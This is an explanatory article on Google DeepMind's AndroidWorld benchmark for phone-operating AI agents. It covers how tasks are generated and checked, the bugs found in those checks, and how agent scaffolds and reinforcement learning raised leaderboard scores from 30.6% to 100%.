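# AndroidWorld: Google DeepMind's benchmark for AI agents that operate Android phones

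## What is AndroidWorld, and how does it set and check a task?

AndroidWorld is a test environment for AI agents that operate Android phones. Such an agent reads the phone's screen, chooses actions and carries them out to reach a stated goal. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind and Google, introduced AndroidWorld in a paper of the same name and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The agent works on a running phone simulated in software. Its tasks are of 116 everyday kinds across 20 apps, such as writing notes, keeping a calendar or changing settings. When the agent stops, code inspects the phone to determine whether the agent reached the goal.

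Agents are usually measured by their success rate, the share of tasks they complete, with one attempt at each task unless stated otherwise. The best agent in the original paper completed 30.6%. Favreau, Lo and colleagues, who built a phone agent called Minitap, report in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) that the benchmark's public leaderboard listed five systems at 100% by November 2026.

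Most of these agents have two parts, a base model and a scaffold. The base model is the language model, or vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text), that makes the decisions. The scaffold is the prompts, memory, tools and division of labour that developers build around the model so it can operate a phone. An agent's success rate measures the performance of the model and scaffold combined.

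### What earlier tests missed

Before 2024, most tests of phone agents didn't use a working phone. Researchers recorded people doing tasks, then scored an agent by how closely its steps matched the recording. This method scales well. Android in the Wild, the largest such collection in Rawles and colleagues' comparison, has more than 30,000 instructions across at least 357 apps. But there is usually more than one right way to do something on a phone. If the person scrolled down to find a contact and the agent used the search box, the agent lost marks for a good step. A recording also can't show how an agent responds when an app freezes, or whether it notices a wrong tap and goes back.

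A live test can check the outcome instead. Several existed by 2024, mostly for websites and desktop computers, but Rawles and colleagues found only one for phones, B-MoCA. It had 31 tasks and still measured success by comparing the agent's logs with logs of human demonstrations.

The other live tests mostly had fixed tasks. OSWorld, a desktop benchmark with checks much like AndroidWorld's, has 369 tasks, each with one starting point and one goal. Developers can tune an agent to a fixed list like that without making it any better at the kind of work it represents. MiniWoB++, an older set of web tasks, varied its tasks at random, but it used tiny artificial web pages.

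AndroidWorld combines the random variation of MiniWoB++ with outcome checks on real apps. Checking outcomes was the hard part because a calendar app, unlike a game, has no score to show whether the user got what they wanted. Human judging takes time and money on every run, and Rawles and colleagues considered language models still too imperfect as judges. They instead used the Android Debug Bridge, a standard developer tool, to access the phone's system state, meaning the files, app databases and settings stored on the device rather than what the screen shows.

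### A phone stuck in October 2023

The phone is an emulator, software that runs a complete virtual Android phone on a computer. It imitates a Pixel 6 with Android 13 and needs only 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space, so it can run on a laptop. AndroidWorld resets the clock to the same moment on 15 October 2023 for each task, so "tomorrow" always means the same date.

Some of the 20 apps come with Android, so the Android version determines their versions. The rest are open-source apps from F-Droid, a public repository, and AndroidWorld installs a fixed version of each. Every app must work offline and without a login, and must keep its data on the device. These conditions make the outcome checks possible, because the Debug Bridge cannot reach records on a company's server.

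Most of the chosen apps have more than a million downloads. Rawles and colleagues included a few less popular ones because their screens resemble those of widely used apps. They concede that open-source apps tend to have clumsier interfaces and fewer shortcuts than big commercial ones, which may make the tasks harder than their everyday equivalents. The calendar app features in 17 tasks, the settings app in 15, a note-taking app in 14, a recipe app in 13 and the drawing app in only one, so being bad with calendars lowers an agent's score far more than being unable to draw.

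The same software can also run 92 of the MiniWoB++ web tasks on the phone. These have a separate score and do not count among AndroidWorld's 116 tasks.

### What the agent receives and what it can do

At each step the agent can request the current state of the screen, which includes a full-resolution screenshot and the accessibility tree. The tree is Android's structured text description of the elements on the screen, made for assistive software such as screen readers. AndroidWorld also simplifies the tree into a list showing each element's text, its position and whether it responds to a tap or a scroll.

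An agent may use either form or both. A common way to combine them is Set-of-Mark, which draws a numbered box around each element in the screenshot, so the model can specify a tap on "element 7" without working out its coordinates.

The phone's screen may still be changing when the agent next observes it, for example because a menu is sliding open. AndroidWorld can delay the observation until the screen appears to have settled, which it judges by rules of thumb.

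The agent can tap, long-press, scroll in four directions, type, press Enter, and go back or home. It can also open an app by name or wait. Two more actions, which have no counterpart on a real phone, let it submit an answer to a question and declare the task finished or infeasible. AndroidWorld also provides some direct commands, such as one that sends a text message without touching the screen, for researchers who want to study agents that combine such commands with screen actions.

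### A task from start to finish

The basic unit is the task template: an instruction with slots, together with the code that prepares the phone, checks the result and cleans up. Filling the slots with particular values produces a task instance, one concrete task. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a shopping-list app, and a template with this instruction:

> Put {item} on the shopping list, quantity {quantity}.

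AndroidWorld starts with a seed, a number that determines the random values used to fill a template's slots. One seed might give "lemons" and 4, and another "rye bread" and 1. Anyone who runs the template with the same seed gets the same values, so two laboratories can give their agents identical tasks. Because the slots can take so many values, the 116 templates yield millions of possible instances.

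Next, code prepares the phone. It empties the shopping list and writes in a few decoy rows, so that the agent meets a list somebody appears to be using:

| Item | Quantity |
|---|---|
| lemonade | 4 |
| limes | 2 |
| rice | 1 |

The code that generates the decoys has to exclude any row that would complete the task before the agent starts, such as "lemons, 4".

Then the agent receives the instruction. It has a step budget, the maximum number of actions it may take. A person might need six actions for this task: open the app, tap the add button, type the name, tap the quantity field, type the number, and save. AndroidWorld allows about twice as many actions as people needed, so the budget would be 12.

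When the agent declares that it has finished, the check runs. It ignores the screen and reads the app's database:

```
before = rows in the list when the agent started
after  = rows in the list now

added   = rows in after that are missing from before
removed = rows in before that are missing from after

if added is exactly [("lemons", 4)] and removed is empty:
    score = 1
else:
    score = 0
```

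The score does not depend on how the agent completes the task. An agent scores 1 whether it typed the name or picked it from a list of suggestions. It scores 0 if it renamed the lemonade row, because a decoy is then missing. It also scores 0 if it filled in the form correctly but never pressed save, even though the screen shows "lemons, 4".

Favreau and colleagues, who ran the official code unmodified, note that a task counts as solved only if the agent ended the episode itself and the check returned a value above 0.5. An agent that adds the lemons but keeps using the app until its budget runs out therefore fails.

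Finally, code deletes the shopping list's rows, ready for the next task. This cleanup does not always reset everything. In experiments for *ColorAgent* (2025), another phone agent, some apps kept their state from one task to the next; the camera, for example, might still be in video mode. The researchers therefore reset six of the apps before any task that used them. Favreau and colleagues found a more serious problem with tasks that clear the phone's storage. These also delete the map app's offline map, so later map tasks run without it unless the agent downloads it again.

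### Seeds and step budgets in practice

Rawles and colleagues used seed 30 for their main results, and it remains in use. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) tested eleven agents on seeds 30, 42 and 20261008, and Favreau and colleagues studied an early version of Minitap on seeds 30 and 31. Changing the seed alone can move an agent's score by several points. Google Research's public code repository, *AndroidWorld*, has an option to run several instances of each template, but one pass through all 116 templates is enough to produce a success rate.

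On 18 November 2024, Google Research reset the step budgets to about twice the human average, to give agents enough time and make the benchmark cheaper to run, so earlier scores may be based on different limits. In the present code, each template has a complexity number, and the budget is ten times that number, rounded down. The median budget is 12 actions. In the paper's task list, budgets range from 10, for tasks such as switching a setting on or off, to 120, for one long task in the map app.

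Not everyone applies the official step budgets. Favreau and colleagues connected Minitap so that a whole task counted as one AndroidWorld step, which kept the budget from taking effect. They relied instead on a 30-minute cap and their own internal step limit. In 35 of the 193 successful runs by Minitap's early version (18.1%), the agent took more actions on the device than the budget would have allowed. Zhang let agents take up to 100 actions and then applied the official limit to the recorded runs. Of the 329 runs by Zhang's own agent that had passed the official check, 47 had exceeded the limit. Success rates with and without the budget differ enough to reorder agents whose scores are close.

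### What the checks look at

The task list in the paper gives a method of checking for each template. Counting the entries gives this breakdown:

| What the code examines | Templates |
|---|---|
| Rows in an app's database | 50 |
| Files on the device | 24 |
| A text that must match an expected one | 20 |
| System settings and services | 14 |
| Elements on the screen | 7 |
| Files and a database together | 1 |

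The labels are slightly imprecise. Nine calendar templates are listed under databases although the agent has to reply in words, and four of the text-matching templates are tasks that change something on the phone. Even so, AndroidWorld mostly checks what the phone has stored.

Rawles and colleagues prefer stored state for several reasons. It is accurate because the check reads the same records as the app. The check can keep working after a redesign, which may move a button or reword a label without changing the database. The same code can also work for many apps, since a test for whether a certain file exists works equally well for notes, recordings and drawings, and many Android apps keep their data in SQLite databases.

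The seven screen checks cover cases where inspecting stored state is impractical, such as a form that the agent must fill in and leave unsaved. These checks are brittle. One of them looks for two elements with the same label in the clock app. Favreau and colleagues ran most of their tests on Android 14, where the app has only one such element, so no agent could pass the check and all 24 runs failed.

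Checking stored state can also wrongly fail an agent. Android stores screen brightness as a number up to 255. Zhang found that the settings screen displays 100% for any value from 249 upwards, but the official check accepts only 255, so an agent can drag the slider to a displayed 100% and still fail.

### Partial credit, and tasks that ask a question

Some tasks combine two simpler ones. For example, the shopping task could also require a calendar entry for the trip to the shop. Each half already has its own setup and check, and the two don't interfere with each other, so the combined check can run both and average the scores. An agent that added the lemons but not the calendar entry would score 0.5.

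The half mark of 0.5 is mainly meant to show developers that an agent is making progress. It could also guide an agent that learns by trial and error. It doesn't raise the success rate, because only scores above 0.5 count as successes.

The larger division is between tasks that change the device and tasks that ask about it. The paper lists 91 templates in the first group and 25 in the second. A question version of the shopping example would be "How many lemons are on the list?" The agent must find the right row, leave the list unchanged and submit "4". The code wrote the rows itself, so it can work out the correct answer by looking up a value, counting entries or adding them up, depending on the question. It then compares the result with the agent's answer. The instruction specifies the form of the answer, such as a single number or a list of titles separated by commas, so that a correct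 answer does not fail because of its wording.

Decoys need more care in question tasks because some would change the right answer, as a second row of lemons would. Each template therefore specifies which entries must not appear in the random filler.

Rawles and colleagues wrote the question tasks as structured data entries, whereas each task that changes the device has its own small program. They chose this format to make new questions easy to add, and they tried having a language model draft them. The model left out fields, made up others and sometimes phrased the question too vaguely, so a person had to review each draft. Correcting a draft could still be quicker than writing an entry from scratch.

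### The bug hunt, and the bugs that got away

A benchmark of this kind depends on its checking code, and that code can be wrong. During development Rawles and colleagues recruited six volunteers with good programming skills and split the tasks equally among them. The volunteers carried out their tasks, rated how hard and how long they were, sorted them into categories and reported whatever seemed broken. They turned up more than 30 bugs, which the developers fixed. (The human success rate of 80% comes from a separate exercise with two software engineers.)

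Some bugs remained, and Zhang found five templates whose official checks reject a correct result. Two are the brightness tasks. A third adds a file extension to a name that already has it, and a fourth expects a file without the extension the app adds by default. In the fifth, the agent must copy entries from a file where each relevant entry ends in a marker word, but the check only accepts the entries without that word, so an agent that copies them exactly fails. The early version of Minitap and its variants failed that task in all 24 runs.

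Filling templates with random values can cause another kind of fault, where a template works for most values but fails for a few. Favreau and colleagues describe a template that asks the agent to delete the items mentioning a certain word. The word is drawn from 120 options, 8 of which have a capital letter, but the check searches a lower-case copy of the text. For those 8 words, it finds no matches and counts deleting nothing as correct. Six volunteers going through the tasks by hand could easily miss a fault like that. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes more generally that AndroidWorld's preparation code makes impossible tasks less likely, but no automated process checks beforehand that each randomly generated configuration is feasible.

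These problems seem to have had little effect on scores so far. When Zhang corrected the five faulty checks and let agents run past the official budget, 0 to 12 of each agent's 348 results changed, or at most 3.4%. An error of that size hardly matters for an agent that completes a third of the tasks, but it is about as large as the entire failure rate of agents that score in the high nineties.

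## How well did the first agents do, and why did they fail?

M3A, short for Multimodal Autonomous Agent for Android, completed about a third of the tasks in 2024. Rawles and colleagues built it so they would have a capable agent to run on their benchmark. It consists of prompts around a general-purpose base model, which they did not train on phone tasks, and it works in a loop.

### How M3A works

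At each step, M3A gives the base model the instruction, the permitted actions, guidelines for operating a phone, and a list of the elements in the accessibility tree. The full version adds two screenshots, one plain and one with Set-of-Mark boxes, while a text-only version leaves out the screenshots. The model replies with a reason and a single action, which M3A carries out on the phone.

M3A then calls the model again to review the result, giving it the screens from before and after the action, the action itself and the reason for it. The model writes a short summary of what the action was for, whether it worked, why it may have failed and what to try next. M3A adds the summary to a history that it includes in later prompts.

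Suppose the agent in the shopping-list example taps "save" while the quantity field is still empty, and the app keeps the form open. If the log recorded only "tapped save", the model might well tap it again. M3A's summary can also record that the form stayed open, probably because the quantity was missing, and the next prompt includes that explanation. The design borrows from two earlier prompting methods: ReAct, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Reflexion, in which it comments on how its attempts turned out.

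The history is made of summaries, so any detail the model leaves out is lost once the screen changes. The loop is also slow. M3A averaged 3.9 minutes per task, and its text-only version averaged 2.5 minutes. Rawles and colleagues estimate that agents took about three times as long as people.

### Two agents for comparison

M3A-Simple is M3A without the guidelines or the second call that reviews each action. It measures what a base model can do with minimal prompting.

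Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) designed SeeAct for websites in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. At each step, the model looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, then picks the matching element from a multiple-choice list. Matching a description to an element, which researchers call grounding, was the weak point. When people did the matching, SeeAct completed 51.1% of tasks on live websites, but the best automatic method trailed human matching by 20–30%.

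Rawles and colleagues adapted SeeAct to phones by adding actions such as scrolling, long-pressing and opening an app. They took the list of choices from the accessibility tree, because Android apps have no web-page code. The original SeeAct used a trained ranking model to cut the hundreds of elements on a typical web page to 50. They left this model out of the phone version because most phone screens have fewer than 50 candidates once elements that don't respond to touch are excluded.

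### The 2024 results

The base models were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 27-billion-parameter version of the open model Gemma 2. All three are now long out of date. The last column gives results on MobileMiniWoB++, the phone version of the simple MiniWoB++ web tasks.

| Agent | Input | Base model | AndroidWorld (%) | MobileMiniWoB++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
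| Human | Screen | – | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| M3A | Accessibility tree | GPT-4 Turbo | 30.6 | 59.7 |
| M3A | Set-of-Mark and tree | GPT-4 Turbo | 25.4 | 67.7 |
| M3A | Set-of-Mark and tree | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.8 | 40.3 |
| M3A-Simple | Accessibility tree | GPT-4 Turbo | 19.8 | 67.7 |
| M3A | Accessibility tree | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.4 | 57.4 |
| SeeAct | Screenshot and tree | GPT-4 Turbo | 15.5 | 66.1 |
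| M3A-Simple | Accessibility tree | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.7 | 55.2 |
| M3A | Accessibility tree | Gemma 2 | 9.5 | 45.6 |
| M3A-Simple | Accessibility tree | Gemma 2 | 3.4 | 35.5 |

Some of these percentages don't come to a whole number of tasks. Of 116 tasks, 30.6% is 35.5 tasks, and 25.4%, 22.8% and 19.4% also give half tasks. The 2024 figures most likely include half marks for combined tasks, although half marks don't count as successes under the rule that Favreau and colleagues describe. If so, M3A fully completed slightly fewer than 30.6% of the tasks. A different abstract by Rawles and colleagues, on Google's publication page, reports 27% for M3A.

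The cleanest comparison is between M3A and M3A-Simple, because the model and the input stay the same and only the scaffold changes. The fuller scaffold added 10.8 points with GPT-4 Turbo, 4.7 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 6.1 with Gemma 2, whose score nearly tripled. M3A-Simple lacks both the guidelines and the review of each action, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

The choice of base model mattered at least as much. With the full scaffold and the accessibility tree, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered the success rate by 11.2 percentage points, and replacing it with Gemma 2 lowered it by 21.1. GPT-4 Turbo in the stripped-down scaffold did about as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro in the full one.

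Adding screenshots had no consistent effect. It lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 5.2 points and raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 3.4. Zheng and colleagues had already found that when elements on web pages were marked with numbered boxes, GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, often described the right element but gave the number of a different one.

SeeAct differs from M3A in several ways, so its 15.5% is harder to interpret. With the same base model, it did worse than even M3A-Simple. Rawles and colleagues found that it handled long presses and swipes badly and often chose unsuitable actions because it picked one before seeing the list of elements. Its memory also held its actions but not their results. On tasks that required memory, it could scroll up and down until it ran out of steps.

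### Simple web tasks gave a different ranking

Rawles and colleagues ran the agents on 62 of the 92 MobileMiniWoB++ tasks, the subset that other studies had used. Android replaces some of the web controls with its own, such as its date picker.

With GPT-4 Turbo, the text-only M3A that had come first on AndroidWorld scored 59.7% on these web tasks, below SeeAct at 66.1% and M3A-Simple at 67.7%. A developer who had tested only on these tasks would have had little reason to build the full M3A.

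Rawles and colleagues suggest that simple tasks benefit less from elaborate prompting. That fits the results for GPT-4 Turbo and roughly fits those for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gained only 2.2 points from the full scaffold. But Gemma 2, the weakest model, gained 10.1 points.

The paper's explanation for the effect of screenshots is less convincing. GPT-4 Turbo in the full M3A did better on the web tasks with Set-of-Mark, reaching 67.7%, and the paper proposes that the marked screenshots make up for an accessibility tree that is often incomplete on web pages. But M3A-Simple reached the same score from the tree alone, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 57.4% to 40.3% when it received the screenshots. The differences between GPT-4 Turbo's scores are also small, since eight points is only five of the 62 tasks.

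### The human score of 80%

People completed every MobileMiniWoB++ task but only 80.0% of AndroidWorld's. The 80.0% figure became the standard reference for "human level" on the benchmark, although it comes from only two software engineers, who did the tasks on an emulator with one attempt at each. Most of their errors were misread instructions or small slips.

The public leaderboard gives the same 80.0% but lists it as the result of three trials, which doesn't match the other description. The number doesn't show which description is right. It is probably rounded, since 93 out of 116 tasks would be 80.2%.

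Whichever account is right, the 80% figure measures how often two engineers got a fiddly task exactly right on the first try, under a check that can fail them for one wrong character. It is not a ceiling, because a person who misreads a date could do the task correctly on a second attempt. Some of the failures may also have come from the faulty checks that Zhang later found. An agent that scores above 80% has been more careful than the two engineers were on one pass through the list, but that doesn't show it is better than people at using a phone.

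### Four kinds of failure

M3A's mistakes were mostly different from the engineers'. Rawles and colleagues sorted M3A's into four kinds and give an example of each, but they don't give counts, so it isn't clear which kind lowered its score the most.

Perceptual errors occur when the model misses something plainly visible in the screenshot. In one run, it overlooked that a checkbox was still empty and carried on as if it were ticked.

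In a reasoning error, the model misinterprets the task or the state of the screen. M3A once treated an empty name field as already filled in and typed the body of a note into it. The agent's stated reasoning was coherent apart from that mistaken premise, but it never recovered.

Some failures came from a lack of information about how an app works. When M3A had to delete a list of items, it kept searching for a command to delete them all at once, which the app didn't have. A person would probably have looked once, then deleted the items one by one.

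The remaining failures are in grounding, which also held SeeAct back on websites. The model chooses an action but can't turn it into the right touch. For example, when M3A had to add text at the top of a document, it tapped the text area, which put the cursor at the end, so the new text went in at the bottom. Agents also had trouble with sliders and often failed to correct typing errors.

Memory was another weakness. Agents struggled to copy information from one app to another, multiply numbers they had seen earlier, or keep track of what they had scrolled past. This is unsurprising for M3A, whose history includes a number only if the model happens to write it into a summary. Agents also sometimes failed when a setting was already correct and they only had to confirm it.

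### What happened when the seed changed

The scores in the table come from one seed, so each agent faced a single version of each task. To see how much the seed mattered, Rawles and colleagues ran their best agent, text-only M3A with GPT-4 Turbo, on three seeds. It scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%, an average of 29.0%. They kept 30.6% as the main result for consistency with earlier work, which also reported results from single seeds.

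The best and worst of the three runs differ by 6.9 points, or eight tasks. That is more than the 5.2-point difference between M3A's two input formats with GPT-4 Turbo, so the table is weak evidence that this model performs better without screenshots. The 10.8-point advantage over M3A-Simple is more reliable. The agents in the table did face identical task instances, which removes some of the random variation.

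In a second experiment, Rawles and colleagues ran each of five tasks 20 times with the same seed and 20 times with varying seeds. The tasks were editing a note, adding an expense, deleting calendar events, deleting a file and counting sports activities. Even with the same seed and the model's randomness setting at zero, the agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same task instance.

Changing the seed made a larger difference. With a fixed seed, the agent failed to edit a note or add an expense, and it rarely completed either of the deletion tasks. With varied seeds, it completed the editing and adding tasks fairly often, and the difference was statistically significant for these two tasks. Repeating one seed many times therefore gives a precise success rate, but only for that seed's particular values.

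Rawles and colleagues also thought these occasional successes could help train agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent needs some successes to learn from, and it may get them by trying a seemingly impossible task under a different seed.

### How one value can change a task

Although a seed only fills in values, it can turn a hopeless task into a manageable one because those values can change what the agent has to do. In the shopping-list example, suppose the app sets the quantity to 1 by default. If the seed produces "rye bread" and 1, the agent can type the name and save. If it produces "lemons" and 4, the agent also has to find the quantity field, clear it and type a new number, and it can fail at any of these steps.

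An item's position also matters. An agent that has to delete the lemons may find them at the top of the screen under one seed and have to scroll to them under another. Rawles and colleagues mention scrolling to hidden elements as one of the things that vary, along with the number of items to change and the type and length of the text to enter.

In the note-editing template, the seed determines whether the agent must add text at the top of the note, add it at the bottom or replace the contents. An agent that can't place the cursor at the top of a note will fail on seeds that require the first edit, no matter how many times the run is repeated, but may do well on the other two.

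Rawles and colleagues also tested M3A on an emulated Pixel 5 with Android 12 instead of the usual Pixel 6 with Android 13. It scored 28.4%, within the range of the three seeds, so the change of layout seems to have had little effect. This was a mild test because both are Google phones and run neighbouring versions of Android. AndroidWorld does not make such changes by itself. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, it randomly varies the values in a task but does not systematically vary other conditions, such as the interface's theme.

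## How high do agents score now, and what produced the rise?

The best score on AndroidWorld's public leaderboard rose from 30.6% in May 2024 to 100% in 2026. Google Research hosts the leaderboard but doesn't verify the results. Developers run the benchmark themselves and send in their scores, almost always from a single trial.

The leaderboard has two types of entries. "Models" are base models with a fairly simple prompt and one model call per step. "AI agents" have an elaborate scaffold that splits the work across several calls or models, or gives one model extra memory and planning.

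### From the mid-40s to 100%

Scores reached the mid-40s around the start of 2025. Aria-UI scored 44.8% by giving GPT-4o a second model to locate elements on the screen, the step that had limited SeeAct's score. UI-TARS, a 72-billion-parameter model trained to operate screens, scored 46.6%. In September 2025, AutoGLM-Mobile, a much smaller trained model, scored 80.2%, nearly the same as the two human engineers.

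Scaffolded agents pulled ahead that autumn. DroidRun's score rose from 78.4% on 19 September to 91.4% on 6 October. Both entries listed the same two base models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the gain probably came from the scaffold. AGI-0 reported 97.4% in October.

On 9 November 2026, Favreau and colleagues found five systems at 100%: FluizAI, Kirk Engine, agent-qa, AGI-0 and MobileRun (formerly DroidRun). AGI-0's 100% appears only in a note on the leaderboard, and its developer reported 97.4%.

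| Date | System | Type | Input | Success rate (%) | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | M3A | AI agent | Accessibility tree | 30.6 | 1 |
| Apr 2025 | Agent S2 | AI agent | Screenshot | 54.3 | 1 |
| Aug 2025 | Mobile-Agent-v3 | AI agent | Screenshot | 73.3 | 1 |
| Oct 2025 | DroidRun | AI agent | Screenshot and tree | 91.4 | 1 |
| Oct 2025 | AGI-0 | AI agent | Screenshot | 97.4 | 1 |
| Nov 2026 | Five systems | AI agent | Screenshot, with or without tree | 100.0 | 1 each |
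| Jan 2025 | UI-TARS (72B) | Model | Screenshot | 46.6 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Seed1.5-VL | Model | Screenshot and tree | 62.1 | 1 |
| Sept 2025 | AutoGLM-Mobile (9B) | Model | Screenshot and tree | 80.2 | 1 |
| Oct 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Model | Screenshot | 69.7 | 1 |
| Jan 2026 | MAI-UI (235B) | Model | Screenshot | 76.7 | Not stated |

In November 2026, the highest score for a "model" on the leaderboard was still 80.2%. *HyMobileAgent* (2026), a trained model that isn't on the leaderboard, scored 82.6%. The last 20 points came almost entirely from scaffolded agents, though their base models also improved. MobileRun's 100% entry uses GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than the two DroidRun used to score 91.4%.

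Testing different scaffolds with the same base model gives a better idea of what a scaffold contributes. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini Flash 3.0 on all 116 tasks in several set-ups. It completed 49.1% with a simple prompt, 71.6% with the scaffold from the FinalRun agent, and 81.9% with MobileRun's. The simple prompt came from a different model, Qwen3-VL, which may have lowered Gemini's score, but that alone probably doesn't explain gaps of about 23 and 33 points.

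### What Minitap's five agents add

Favreau and colleagues began with a version of Minitap in which one base model planned, read the screen, chose actions and carried them out. They then designed the full system to address three kinds of failure in that version: it lost track of completed steps in long tasks, the text it typed didn't always arrive as intended, and it repeated actions that had already failed.

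The full system divides the work among five agents, each with its own instructions and a narrower view of the task. For the shopping-list example, the Planner would break the instruction into subgoals, such as opening the list and adding the lemons. The Contextor collects the screenshot, the accessibility tree and the date. The Cortex uses these to decide what to do next, and the Executor turns the decision into exact commands, such as a tap on a particular button. The Orchestrator tracks the subgoals and calls the Planner for a new plan if one fails.

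Ordinary code handles much of the rest. After Minitap types something, the code reads the field back and reports to the Cortex whether the contents match. A loop detector warns the Cortex if, for instance, it takes the same action on the same screen three times within 12 steps. If a second warning follows before Minitap reaches a new screen, the subgoal counts as failed. Before Minitap stops, a language model also checks the phone against every requirement in the instruction.

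To measure what each part was worth, Favreau and colleagues removed parts of the system and re-ran it on 90 of the 116 tasks, with two seeds:

| Configuration | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 79.4 |
| Without the loop detector | 80.0 |
| Without the comparison of typed text | 78.9 |
| Without the final check of the goal | 76.1 |
| Without strictly one-at-a-time commands | 80.0 |
| Without combined screenshot and tree | 76.1 |
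| Without a notepad for facts seen earlier | 80.0 |
| One agent, with the other mechanisms | 53.3 |
| One agent, with none of them | 41.7 |

Dividing the work added 26.1 points. The other mechanisms together added 11.7 points to a single agent, but removing any one of them from the full system made no statistically significant difference. Some were rarely needed. For example, the code compared typed text with the intended text 387 times and found 14 mismatches, and Minitap corrected only two of them.

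The reason dividing the work helped so much is less clear. Favreau and colleagues suggest that each agent does better when it sees only what it needs. But they labelled only 12 of the single agent's 105 failures as problems with keeping track of the task. The largest group, 31 failures, came from misreading the screen or tapping the wrong element, which dividing the work doesn't obviously fix.

The scaffold also depends heavily on having a strong base model as the Cortex. Minitap completed 79.4% of the 90 tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro in that role, but only 10.0% when a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, replaced it there. Using the small model for every role except the Cortex did no measurable harm. The full system takes a median of 281 seconds per task, compared with 137 for the single agent, and costs about $1.30 per task.

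Dividing the work among several agents doesn't seem to help on short tasks. On the 62 simple web tasks of MobileMiniWoB++, the full system scored 70.2%, while a single agent with all the other mechanisms scored 78.2%. Rawles and colleagues saw something similar in 2024, when the full M3A did worse on MobileMiniWoB++ than its stripped-down version.

The version of Minitap in these tests averaged 83.2% on all 116 tasks. Favreau and colleagues then spent 27 rounds improving it on AndroidWorld tasks. For example, they told the agents to read a whole list before counting anything in it, and added tools for arithmetic and reading long lists. A few of the new rules apply only to instructions with certain wording.

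The final system from Favreau and colleagues averaged 98.0% on three held-out seeds. It solved 94.0% of tasks in all three attempts and every task at least once, so its 100% is a pass@3 score, whereas the leaderboard's five entries at 100% are each based on one attempt per task. The system also ran without the official step budget, which 35 of its 341 successful runs exceeded. Favreau and colleagues did not repeat the removal tests on the final system, so it is unknown which changes produced the last 15 points.

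### How trial and error trained a 9-billion-parameter model

AutoGLM-Mobile reached 80.2% through changes to the model itself. *MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI trained it from GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, an open model that completed 7.7% of AndroidWorld's tasks.

First, the model learned to imitate about 98,000 steps from demonstrations, which raised its score to 48.1%. Demonstrations show what someone did but not why, so Xu and colleagues then had a language model propose a reason and an action for each step. They kept the reason only if the action matched the demonstrator's. Training on these explained steps raised the score to 66.2%.

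The last stage was reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The model attempts the same task 16 times, and AndroidWorld's success check gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The training method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

```
advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation
```

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about -0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from, and the time spent running them is wasted.

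Xu and colleagues adapted this method to phone tasks, where successes are rare and every attempt is slow. They store successes on hard tasks and reuse them in later training. If a task produces only failures for two consecutive rounds, they use it less often and later drop it. They also give shorter solutions a larger reward. If the shortest success on a task takes 6 actions, a success that takes 12 gets half the reward.

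A second model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 56.8% before reinforcement learning with these additions and 71.1% after it. The score fell to 63.6% without the stored successes, 64.8% without the removal of hopeless tasks and 69.1% without the preference for short solutions.

For the 9-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning added 14.0 points and brought the score to 80.2%. Earlier imitation training had added 40.4 points, though from a very low starting score. With compressed screenshots, the finished model scored only 75.8%.

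AndroidWorld suits this kind of training because its checks are exact and run automatically. Xu and colleagues had no such checks for their training tasks on AndroidLab, another phone benchmark, so they trained a second model to judge success. That model was right 86% of the time, and learning progressed less smoothly than on AndroidWorld. Their 2,000 AndroidWorld training tasks came from the benchmark's own templates, filled with different values from those in the test.

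Reinforcement learning doesn't always help this much. In *OpenMobile*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how high a model could score when trained on data that anyone can inspect. Leading trained models then scored near 70%, but their developers kept the training data private. Models trained on public datasets scored only about 30%.

Cheng and colleagues generated 2,800 instructions and recorded 34,000 steps in AndroidWorld's emulator. A weaker model worked on each task until a monitor detected that it had gone wrong, and a stronger model then took over and corrected the mistake. Training on the stronger model's steps brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 64.7%, and adding reinforcement learning gave no significant improvement. These results may differ from MobileRL's because Cheng and colleagues kept the benchmark's own instructions out of their training tasks.

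### General-purpose models

Google reported 69.7% for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025. Scores for newer general-purpose models are harder to establish. *HyMobileAgent* lists 80.2% for Gemini 3.1, 70.7% for GPT-5.4-Pro and 56.0% for Claude 4.7 Opus, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

When Lim and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 65.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.1%, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scored 54.3%. They say Google has published no AndroidWorld score for either Gemini model.

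Reported scores for Qwen3.6-27B, an older open model, differ even more. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists it at 70.3%, while Lim and colleagues measured 27.6%. The UI-Venus-2 report has no AndroidWorld score for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.6, although it gives both models' results on MobileWorld, a newer and harder phone benchmark.

Differences in set-up probably explain much of this. Lim and colleagues gave the proprietary models a prompt written for Qwen3-VL, whereas a developer can tune the prompt to its own model. Settings also affect scores. Qwen3.8-27B fell from about 54% to 39.7% when Lim and colleagues switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

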